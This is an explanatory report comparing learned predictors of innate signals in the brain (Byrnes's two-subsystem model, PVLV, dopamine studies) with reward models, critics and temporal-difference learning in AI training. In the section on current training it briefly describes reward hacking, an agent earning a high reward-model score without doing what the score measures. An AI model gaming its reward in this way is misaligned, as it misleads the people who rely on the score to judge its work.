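# Learned predictors of innate signals in the brain compared with reward models and value functions in AI

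## Innate signals, learned predictors and their counterparts in machine learning

Animals are born with certain reactions, such as enjoying sugar, feeling pain from a burn and salivating when food is in the mouth. The brain also appears to learn predictors of these reactions, and a prediction can trigger the bodily response or influence a decision well before the original stimulus arrives. Engineers who train AI systems build similar components, including networks that estimate how a human judge would rate an answer (reward models) and networks that estimate how much reward a system will still receive (value functions). Neuroscientists and AI safety researchers are both interested in the resemblance. An agent that acts on predictions of what is good can go wrong in ways that depend on how the predictor learned and what corrects it.

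Food in the mouth makes a person salivate. The taste and the reflex it triggers are an *innate signal*, a reaction or evaluation that comes from genetically specified circuitry. A diner may also salivate on reading the word "risotto" on a menu. The genome can't have wired up a circuit for that word, so the diner must have learned the link from earlier meals. Whatever in the diner's brain turns the word into saliva is a *learned evaluator*, meaning any trained part of a brain or machine whose output stands in for a more basic signal. The food, when it arrives, supplies the *ground truth*, the signal that corrects the evaluator. If the risotto never arrives, the diner should eventually stop salivating at the word.

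### Reward, value and temporal-difference learning

The AI side of the comparison comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) introduces the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the rule that assigns these values is the *reward function*. The *policy*, or actor, chooses actions; for the thermostat, it might be "heater on below 70°F". In a brain, the policy also has to choose thoughts and plans.

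Agents try to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. A *value function*, or critic, estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. Reward and value can easily differ. An agent in a cold room with the heater running gets no reward yet, but the state's value is high because the room will soon be warm. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing the two first among the field's practical pitfalls, and the same confusion causes trouble in discussions of brains, where enjoying a risotto is closer to reward and feeling drawn to order it is closer to value.

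How does an agent learn values without waiting to add up a whole lifetime of rewards? The standard answer goes back to Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Older methods compared each prediction with the final outcome. Sutton's compare each prediction with the next one. The simplest version of temporal-difference (TD) learning makes this change after every step:

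V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has moved to, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor is γ, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* gives usual ranges of 0.01 to 0.5 for α and 0.9 to 0.99 for γ. The target, r + γV(s′), is a revised guess at what V(s) should have been, and the whole bracket is the prediction error.

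Suppose a dinner has two states, reading the menu and seeing the plate arrive, followed by a bite worth a reward of 1. Both states start with a value of 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. At the first dinner, the menu's value stays at 0 because the plate has no value yet, while the plate's value rises to 0.5 because the bite follows it. At the second dinner, the menu's value rises to 0.225 because the plate is now worth 0.5, and the plate's value then rises to 0.75. At the third, the menu's value reaches 0.45. Over many dinners, the plate's value approaches 1 and the menu's approaches 0.9.

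The menu's value rose even though the menu was never paired directly with food. The increase came entirely from the plate's value, which is itself an estimate. Learning one estimate from another makes TD learning both fast and fragile. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* uses simple rules of this family to explain many features of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns, for example, that a bell predicts food. The r in the formula doesn't have to be a reward. If r is salivation, the same rule produces a prediction of salivation.

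### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A thermostat's reward function can be written in one line, but nobody can write such a line for "a helpful answer". Chatbot developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces the reward function with a trained network. Lambert describes the classic recipe in three steps, with figures from InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

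First, developers fine-tune a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. Second, the model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and people mark which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from those choices. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answers another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the policy shifts toward answers that score higher.

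The second step needs a way to turn "A is better than B" into a number for each answer. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) writes out in full. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

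Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 88%. Training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each is −log P and P is the predicted probability of the answer the person chose. The loss is about 0.13 when the right answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when the wrong one does, and the second case changes the network's weights much more. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A reward model's scores therefore rank answers and indicate how far apart they are, based on the comparisons annotators happened to make. They have no natural zero, unlike pain or sweetness, for which the innate circuit fixes what counts as none.

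In the third step the developers add a brake. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form of the reward that the policy receives for answer y to prompt x:

r(x, y) − β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The first term is the reward model's score. In the bracket, π(y|x) is the probability the policy now gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the model gave it before this stage began. Averaged over answers, the bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely gets a penalty of 4.6β. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and they don't trust it far from the text it was trained on.

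The pipeline has a second learned evaluator, the critic. The usual algorithm for the third step, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changes the policy in small, limited steps, based on whether an answer went better or worse than expected. The critic provides that expectation. It is commonly another copy of the language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), its last layer, the *value head*, outputs a single number estimating the reward still to come, given the text so far. Developers build the reward model in almost the same way, as a language model with a layer on top that outputs one number. They train the reward model on human comparisons and then use its score to train the policy, whereas they train the critic on whatever reward the system is receiving.

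*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) ran PPO twice with matched models, data and optimizer settings. The first run rewarded correct answers, and the second used a reward that also took account of how verifiable an answer was. The critic kept the same design in the second run but learned the returns that the new reward produced. In this report's terms, the reward model is *upstream* of the reward because it helps produce it, and the critic is *downstream* because it only predicts it.

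RLHF is an unusual form of reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out. One prompt and one answer make a complete episode, the answer doesn't determine the next prompt, and the discount factor γ is usually 1. The critic predicts reward over a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. An animal's critic, if it has one, must make predictions in a world that continues after each action.

### Which learned evaluators survive in current training

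Both evaluators have lost ground since 2024, for separate reasons.

Where a program could check the answer, the checker replaced the reward model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as scoring each attempt with a deterministic checker such as a unit test or a theorem prover. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's reason, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, which means the agent earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An answer checker is closer to a taste receptor than to a reward model, since it applies a fixed rule that the agent's training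 doesn't change. In Lambert's account, the last stage of R1's training brings back reward models for general preferences, alongside the checkers, because no program can verify tone or tact.

Developers dropped the critic mainly to save money and trouble. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also from DeepSeek, samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to update the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), GRPO needs only about 60% of the memory that PPO does. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes that the group's average is a sampled estimate of the value function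 at the prompt, which is the quantity a critic would estimate. This estimate is coarse. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all answers are right or all are wrong.

Group averages may not be good enough for longer tasks. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning that they generally can't replace a critic when credit has to be assigned over many steps. PPO with a separate critic is still in use, for example in the November 2026 experiment on verifiability, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses less compute by estimating value from the policy's own internal states. Learned rewards are also returning where real checks are too expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the true test of a proposal is an expensive training run,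 so a learned predictor of the gain supplies the reward, and the researchers periodically recalibrate it with selected real runs.

The choice of reward and the choice of critic are independent, and published methods now cover most combinations. The largest closed laboratories have not made their methods public. Critic-free methods are the least promising models of the brain, because they depend on sampling the same situation several times and averaging the results, which an animal cannot do.

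### A part that learns and a part that steers

The neuroscience framework that maps most directly onto this machinery comes from a series of posts by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. It starts from the hypothesis, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through experience, much as a neural network with random initial weights outputs noise until it is trained. Byrnes assigns the cortex and striatum (together about 80% of brain volume) and the cerebellum (about 10%) to this *Learning Subsystem*. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and is important for motivation. The hippocampus and amygdala also belong to the Learning Subsystem, under broad definitions of cortex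 and striatum. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*, which does not learn from scratch and works from birth.

The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the settings, so this is not a claim that the brain is a blank slate, though people tend to hear it that way. The hardwired part can also change somewhat. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive as it wins more fights. Byrnes counts that as a tally with one or a few adjustable numbers, far simpler than a system that builds a model of the world.

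*Two subsystems*, the next post, explains that the hardwired part runs reflexes by itself and sends the learning part its training signals, including reward. The *innate drives* are the components of that reward function. They include "pain is bad", "eating when hungry is good" and, in humans, a range of social drives. Each subsystem has its own senses. A mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark blob overhead and set the animal running without help from the visual cortex. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have attached that reflex to the cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a bird.

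The diner's brainstem likewise has circuits for taste and saliva but no access to knowledge about risotto, so something learned has to link thoughts of the dish to those circuits. Byrnes proposes that a large set of predictors does this, each learning to anticipate one Steering Subsystem signal from the current thoughts in the learning part of the brain. Most would be *visceral predictors*, each dedicated to a single bodily or emotional reaction, such as goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One would estimate *valence*, the brain's overall running assessment of whether a thought or plan is good or bad.

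The division itself is still a hypothesis. Byrnes cites developmental work in which newborns' movements seem to depend mostly on regions below the cortex, but warns that infant studies can mislead, because even a three-month-old has had some 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. He acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex comes with evolved modules, would reject the hypothesis. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in an essay for Asterisk, points to a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts out useless. Marblestone, though sympathetic to the theory, calls it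 "far from validated in its details".

Some years earlier, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had proposed a related idea in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. They argued that the brain optimizes cost functions (measures of error or badness that learning reduces), that these differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that they operate within specialized, pre-structured circuits. Part of their argument is that it may be much easier for a genome to specify a measure of success than to specify the solution. An area that recognizes faces, for example, might begin with a crude innate template of two dots above a line, and later train on facial expressions with error signals from areas that process social reward. Genes and learning would together shape the modules that compute the costs, so one learned part could set the training signal for another.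 Byrnes's version places the innate teaching signals in one small, anatomically defined region, which makes it easier to test and to compare with a reward function in code.

### Candidate matches

The terms from neuroscience and machine learning suggest three pairings, all of them hypotheses. The pairing of visceral predictors with reward models is the most debatable, because such a predictor learns to forecast a signal, as a critic does, but its output may also feed the hardwired circuits that compute reward.

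| In the brain | Hypothesized counterpart in machine learning | Why they might match |
|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | Reward function | Each is a built-in rule that generates the signal from which the rest of the system learns |
| Visceral predictor | Reward model | Each condenses something complicated, a thought or a text, into a judgment that no simple built-in rule could make |
| Valence guess (the learned estimate of valence) | Critic, or value function | Each estimates how well things will turn out before the reward arrives |

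## How a learned predictor comes to stand in for an innate signal

A diner who salivates at the word "risotto" has a predictor that works minutes ahead of the food. Byrnes builds such a predictor from a simpler one that predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, plus a loop that sometimes feeds the simpler predictor's output back to it as the correct answer. He rewrote much of his explanation of the design in 2026, after criticism from readers.

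### Predicting a fraction of a second ahead

Suppose a golfer repeatedly hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later gets hit in the face by a ball. The golfer soon starts to flinch at the shout. Byrnes attributes this to a *short-term predictor*, a learning circuit with three connections. It receives *context*, which can be any signals in the brain that might help, such as sounds, sights and the knowledge that one is playing golf. It sends an *output*, in this case the command to flinch. A moment later, it receives a *supervisor* signal indicating what the output should have been. Here that signal comes from hardwired circuits that react to a blow in the face.

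A simple circuit can work as a crude predictor. If its output should come 0.3 seconds before the supervisor (Byrnes's illustrative figure), the circuit can track which context signals tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does and strengthen their connections to the output. Irrelevant context signals do little harm because their connections stay weak.

This is supervised learning, and it's faster than trial and error because the flinch circuit receives the correct response after every mistake. An agent that receives only a penalty for being hit has to try different responses until one works. An animal can have both the learned predictor and a hardwired reflex. The reflex works from birth, but evolution can't adapt it to the low roof of one particular cave.

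### Override and defer-to-predictor modes

Half a second of warning is enough time to flinch, but the body needs longer to prepare for a meal. Byrnes's main example is digestive enzymes, which do more good if the body starts making them before the food arrives. To predict further ahead, he routes the short-term predictor's output through a switch that hardwired circuitry controls. The switch's position determines both what the body does and which supervisor signal the predictor receives.

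In *override mode*, the hardwired circuitry sends its own signal regardless of the prediction. In *defer-to-predictor mode*, it uses the prediction as if it were the real signal. For digestive enzymes, the circuitry is normally in defer-to-predictor mode, and the body makes enzymes at whatever rate the predictor outputs. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry overrides the predictor with a command to make more. If the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has arrived, the circuitry overrides the predictor with a command to stop.

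The training target for the predictor's output at any moment is therefore

- R, if the hardwired circuitry overrides with the value R;
- the predictor's own output 0.3 seconds later, if the circuitry defers.

Learning moves the earlier output toward this target, so later guesses correct earlier ones. If a diner finds out at 12:10 that the kitchen has closed, the forecast of food drops, and the drop is evidence that the 12:09 forecast was too high. The earlier forecast does not train the predictor to keep the later one high. Byrnes calls the combination of predictor, switch and loop a *long-term predictor*.

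In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's output also brings about what it predicts. A person holding a cracker salivates because the predictor forecasts salivation and the hardwired circuitry, with no evidence either way, follows the forecast. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that TD learning, the textbook theory, explains how an animal comes to predict a reward but doesn't specify what makes it respond to the prediction. Researchers usually assume that the response follows the estimated value. Hennig and colleagues argue that bursts of the chemical messenger dopamine, which many neuroscientists regard as the brain's prediction-error signal, also drive the response directly, whereas in Byrnes's circuit the prediction itself drives it.

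### Why the forecast reaches the next override

A circuit with a horizon of 0.3 seconds can learn to predict something ten minutes away. An override with value R trains the predictor to output R just beforehand. Between overrides, any change in the output counts as an error, so training pushes the output to stay steady. The predictor stops making avoidable errors only if it moves to the value of the next override as soon as the context reveals it, and then stays there. If the next override is uncertain, the predictor settles on the probability-weighted average. For example, when an override of 10 is a hundred times as likely as an override of 0, it outputs about 9.9.

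Training limits what the predictor can output in the meantime, even though the predictor is then being matched to its own output. One reader asked Byrnes why it shouldn't output noise for eight minutes and then jump to the right value once food is clearly on the way. The output after that jump would become the target for the output before it, so each repetition would pull the earlier output closer to the later one until no predictable jump was left.

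When the context stays constant, only an override can correct the circuit's output. Byrnes imagines an ancient worm that digs in the seabed for many minutes, with the same sensations and the same plan throughout. The same inputs give the same output, which then returns as the target, so the error is exactly zero and no connection changes, even if the output is badly wrong. If an override corrects the output, the correction applies to the whole period, because the same inputs pass through the same connections at every moment. Byrnes thinks this is why some exposure therapy works suddenly, after a long stretch in which the fear doesn't change.

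The predictor's output affects what it predicts, unlike a weather forecast. An animal that makes more enzymes is more likely to trigger the override that stops production. Byrnes worked through a case in which the only possible overrides are 0 and 10. At an output of 2, the next override is 0 in 90% of cases, so the average override is 1 and the output falls. At 1.8, the average is 1.5 and the output falls further. At 1.7, the override is 0 in 83% of cases and 10 in the other 17%, so the average is 1.7 and the output stops changing. The prediction is then correct, partly because the body has acted on it.

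Byrnes calls the circuit a toy model. He has worked through it in his head but not simulated it, so its behavior over time is less certain than his description suggests. Another reader noticed that an output that rises and falls every 0.3 seconds would have zero error, just as a steady output would, because it would match its own value 0.3 seconds later. Byrnes agreed, but replied that a predictor whose connections change slowly must give the same output for the same inputs, so it cannot start oscillating. That argument holds for a predictor that is a simple function of its inputs. But real neurons can fire rhythmically under constant input, so a simulation would be a better test than either side's intuition.

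### Learning from four lunches

When the hardwired circuitry defers to the predictor, the predictor does TD learning, in which each guess corrects the one before. TD learning is known to be slow at carrying value back through many steps. In the dinner example, the value had to reach the plate before it could reach the menu. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a ten-minute bus ride to lunch has 2,000 steps. Byrnes gives the example of a vacation planned a month ahead. If the value moved back one step per trip, the planner would need to have taken about 10 million vacations already.

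His answer relies on the context signals. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so a predictor that connects this one signal to food doesn't have to pass anything back through the steps in between.

In a simple example, a lunch trip has four steps: leaving the desk, riding the bus, ordering, and biting into a sandwich. The bite brings a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all values start at 0. The first learner has a separate feature for each step. On each trip, the value of each of the first three steps moves halfway toward the current value of the next step, and the value of the fourth moves halfway toward 1. The second learner has a single feature, "getting lunch", active from the desk to the bite.

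| After lunch | Desk | Bus | Ordering | Bite | "Getting lunch" (one feature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

At the fourth lunch, the desk's value changes for the first time. It moves halfway from 0 to the bus's previous value of 0.125, reaching 0.0625. The single feature's forecast has no error during the first three steps of any trip, because the forecast and its target are the same number. At the bite, the feature's value w changes to w + 0.5(1 − w), so it is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 after the four lunches. The feature is also active at the desk, so the forecast there is 0.9375, fifteen times the first learner's.

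The step-by-step learner takes thirteen lunches for its forecast at the desk to pass 0.9375. If the trip had 2,000 steps, the forecast at the first step would not reach one half until lunch 3,999, which would take almost eleven years at one lunch a day.

Both learners used the same rule, so the second one's long horizon came entirely from the concept it received as input. What a learned evaluator can predict depends on which lasting concepts the rest of the brain (or the rest of an AI system) has already formed. The concept also carries over to a new restaurant on a new bus route, where the first learner would have to start again. But a single lasting feature is the same at the desk as at the first bite, so a body that relied on it alone would salivate for the whole trip. A useful predictor also needs features that mark the stages of the trip.

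Fast learning by itself doesn't show that a brain uses lasting concepts, because engineers can also speed up learning with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent inputs that lets one error correct many earlier steps at once. With a trace that doesn't fade, the first learner would also reach 0.9375 at the desk after four lunches, but it would still have no information about the new bus route.

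The result also depends on leaving out discounting, as Byrnes does for simplicity. With a discount factor of 0.9, the single feature's target in each quiet step would be 0.9 times its own value, so the value would shrink by 5% per step even though the context was constant. It would be about 0.85 after four lunches.

### A sweater upstairs

The same circuit can explain motivation if it predicts valence instead of enzymes. Byrnes's example is a person who feels cold, thinks of a cozy sweater and walks upstairs to put it on. Once the sweater is on, hardwired circuits for warmth and touch override the prediction with positive valence. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, those circuits have no evidence yet that anything good has happened. The person keeps climbing because the learned valence guess is positive and the hardwired circuitry defers to it. The guess is positive because earlier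 thoughts of putting on a sweater ended in a pleasant override. In reinforcement-learning terms, the guess is the critic's estimate. In defer-to-predictor mode, it also becomes the actual valence, the signal that determines whether the current thought persists.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a proposal that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when attention jumps, which he calls "TD learning with sporadic power outages". Suppose someone doing math homework considers taking the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm goes off for an appointment. The thought of the appointment may be pleasant or unpleasant, but it isn't evidence about whether taking the square root was a good idea. An ordinary TD update would still pass the appointment's valence back to the earlier thought, and a learning rate of zero would prevent that. The proposal would also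 help explain how people can drop a half-finished plan, do something else and return to the plan later with their motivation intact.

In the idealized circuit, the next override can be any distance in the future, but in practice forecasts reach only as far ahead as the hardwired circuitry keeps deferring to the predictor. If it defers for ten minutes at a stretch, forecasts can reach about ten minutes ahead, and if it never defers, the predictor stays short-term. The limit also seems to differ between signals. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that predictions of specific bodily reactions fade within seconds if a delay or distraction comes before the outcome, while valence predictions fade much more slowly. For example, if someone needs a job before a crush will agree to a date, the prospect of the date may motivate them to spell-check a cover letter,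 but it won't make their heart race while they do it.

Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Bernard Balleine reported in 1992. Hungry rats learned to press a lever that gave them access to food behind a flap. When the same rats were full, they pressed the lever often but didn't go through the flap. On Byrnes's reading, a specific prediction of food reached the hardwired circuits only near the flap, and those circuits could then take the full stomach into account. At the lever, the rats had only a general positive valence left over from when they were hungry. The flap may also have smelled of food. A more systematic study in 1995 did find that experience of the food in the new hunger state mattered more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones, which fits Byrnes's account.

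Nothing in the basic circuit makes one predictor fade faster than another, so Byrnes has to assume this separately. The enzyme example suggests one way it could happen. If the body cancels enzyme production whenever food takes too long, those cancellations will train the predictor to keep its output low early in a long bus ride.

### The next override or the sum of rewards

Byrnes's circuit differs from the textbook in what it takes "value" to mean. The textbook version is a discounted sum of future rewards, whereas the circuit estimates only the next override. The difference shows up in the learning targets:

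- Textbook (summation): r + γV(s′)
- Byrnes (switch): R if there is an override, and V(s′) if there isn't

The summation target always adds the current reward to the estimate for the next state. In the switch target, the current reward replaces that estimate.

The two definitions agree when a single reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, as in the lunch trip. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss and nothing before that. Under either definition, the value of a position is the expected result of the game. The definitions still differ on earlier moves, which have a reward of zero in the textbook but no reward at all under the switch. An override of zero would pull the estimate toward zero, while having no override leaves it unchanged.

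Byrnes thinks brains are closer to the switch, and his reason is his experience of stubbing his toe. Sometimes it hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't regard the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it was. If the pain counts as −1 per second, an undiscounted sum gives −20 and −40, while the switch gives −1 in both cases because every override has that value. He connects this with the peak-end rule, a finding that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted.

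With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the textbook version gives sums of about −8.8 and −9.9, so the two pains count as almost equally bad. But a reward one minute away would then keep less than 0.2% of its value, and discounting that steep couldn't explain why people spend several minutes looking for a sweater upstairs. At 0.99 per second, the sums are −18 and −33, and the long pain is almost twice as bad. The toe example is limited because it mostly concerns how people remember pain. A brain might add up pain correctly when it learns what to avoid and still keep a poor record of how long the pain lasted.

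Byrnes grants that a sum could produce the same behavior as a switch if the reward function could depend on value. If the reward at each override is r = R − γV(s′), the textbook target r + γV(s′) becomes R, as in the switch. He finds this construction awkward, but it means that behavior alone may not show whether the brain uses a sum or a switch.

Byrnes argues that switching from a sum of future rewards to the next override need not make an agent shortsighted. He considers a jelly bean that is delicious now but will cause a monster to bite his arm off tomorrow. The next override reflects only the taste of the jelly bean, whereas a sum would automatically include tomorrow's loss. But he would think of the monster, and the thought of eating the jelly bean and then losing an arm would have terrible valence. On this account, a consequence can't count against a plan unless the agent thinks of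 it. That demands a lot of the planner, though it fits the way people overlook consequences.

He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two or to be something else, and he suspects that the brain mixes the override and the prediction in adjustable proportions rather than switching fully between them.

### The Primary Value Learned Value model

Separating innate value from learned value is an older idea than Byrnes's circuit. In *PVLV*, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) proposed a model of Pavlovian learning with a *primary value* system for rewards such as food and a *learned value* system for the cues that predict them. They wanted to explain why dopamine neurons at first fire in a burst when an animal receives juice, but after training fire in a burst at the light that precedes the juice, and dip below their normal firing rate if the juice fails to arrive.

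Part of the primary value system responds to the reward itself, and another part learns to expect it. The difference between the two is an error signal, r − r̂, where r is the actual reward and r̂ the expected one. The learned value system attaches value to cues, but with one restriction. It learns only when a primary reward is present or when the primary system expects one:

Δw = ε(r − LV)x if a primary reward is present or expected, and 0 otherwise

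Here LV is the learned value that the cue currently evokes, x is the activity of the cue, w is the strength of the connection between the cue and the learned value, and ε is the learning rate. Without the restriction, the system would unlearn its own predictions. When a dog hears its leash jingle, the walk hasn't started yet, so a system that learned at every moment would reduce the jingle's learned value to zero.

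O'Reilly and colleagues use the leash to illustrate why TD learning may be too easily disrupted to work in animals. The owner may go to the bathroom, turn off the television or check email before the walk, and each variation disturbs the chain of steps along which TD passes value back. They simulated a cue followed by a random number of distracting events, up to 3, 6 or 12, and then a reward with a probability between 10% and 100%. The simplest form of TD learning lost its response to the cue as delays grew longer and rewards rarer. Their model responded reliably to the cue even with up to 12 distractors and a reward only 10% of the time.

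They had tried a range of learning rates and discount factors for TD and given it timing signals, but they hadn't given it an eligibility trace, and they accepted that some version of TD could probably succeed. Their result also limits what the lunch example shows. The cue stayed active until the reward in both models, so TD had a lasting feature much like "getting lunch" and still failed. That feature was the only one in the lunch example, but in the simulation the input also included timing signals and random distractors, and most trials in the hardest conditions ended without a reward.

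Their model also switches between two sources for the dopamine signal. The signal comes from the primary system when a primary reward is present or expected, and from the learned system at other times. O'Reilly and colleagues considered adding the two signals, but a plain sum would count the same reward twice. A partly additive rule worked slightly better in their separate model of working memory, so they weren't strongly committed to the switch either.

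In Byrnes's circuit, a learned value can train further learned values whenever the context changes while the hardwired circuitry defers. This is the big difference from the model by O'Reilly and colleagues, who ruled out such training within the learned value system. They feared a runaway loop, in which a cue causes a dopamine burst that strengthens the cue's own value, which causes a bigger burst. Byrnes's circuit avoids this loop by feeding the prediction back as a target rather than a bonus, so a prediction that merely repeats itself produces no error.

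The two designs differ in how far value should pass along a chain of cues. If a light predicts food and a tone then predicts the light, animals can learn to respond to the tone. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute this second link to other brain areas, and their model implies that a third link should be weak or absent. They found almost no published work on third links, and the two sources they found suggested that the effect is weak if it exists. Byrnes's circuit, like TD learning, should be able to pass value down a longer chain unless something else prevents it.

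Later versions kept the basic division. In a 2010 revision by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, the primary system governs how dopamine cells respond to a reward, and the learned system governs how they respond to a cue. An observation in Byrnes's earlier post *Big picture of phasic dopamine* supports a split like this. In simple TD learning, the response to the light should grow exactly as fast as the response to the juice shrinks, but in experiments it grows faster. Two systems with separate connections could learn at different speeds.

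Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, added a representation of the expected reward, which the cue switches on and the reward switches off. It bridges the gap between cue and reward without a chain of steps, as the concept "getting lunch" does in Byrnes's account. It also explains why dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward comes early but don't dip at the usual reward time. The early reward has already switched off the expectation. Mollick and colleagues fed this representation into their simulations as an input and left the process that maintains it to other models. Neither their model nor Byrnes's circuit explains how an animal first acquires the lasting concept on which its long-range predictions depend.

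## Evidence for and against such predictors in the brain

The strongest evidence that brains learn to predict an innate signal comes from dopamine neurons, whose activity during learning closely resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference (TD) learning.

### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). As the monkeys learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons' burst of firing moved from the juice to the cue, and firing dipped when the expected juice didn't come. O'Reilly and colleagues later set out to model this pattern.

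The formula gives the same result. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 − 0 = 1. After training, the cue raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the cue. The error at the time the juice is due is then 1 − 1 = 0 if it arrives and 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) saw the same shift in 13 mice that learned to associate an odor with a 75% chance of water. Over five sessions, the dopamine response to the water shrank and the response to the odor grew.

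Experiments that use light to control dopamine neurons directly can show that an animal learns from the dopamine signal, which recordings can't show. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* cites several such experiments. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes a plausible mechanism, in which an unexpected reward releases dopamine in the striatum and the dopamine strengthens the inputs that were active just beforehand. A short-term predictor would need that kind of update to learn which context signals come before its supervisor signal.

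### Learning backward from the reward

An animal could also learn what a cue means by waiting for a reward and then checking its memory for what came before. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, built a model on this idea, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). It estimates how often the cue came before a reward and converts the answer into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

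p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose an animal has heard 20 tones and received 10 rewards, each just after a tone. Then p(cue | reward) is 1, and because rewards are half as common as tones, the chance of a reward after a tone is 0.5. In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops, when the mice expect nothing. But the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

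They also looked for a dopamine response that shifted gradually from the reward back to the cue, as step-by-step TD learning predicts, and didn't find one. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes's circuit, which doesn't require this gradual shift. In the lunch example, the lasting concept "getting lunch" let the forecast appear at the desk without first appearing during the bus ride.

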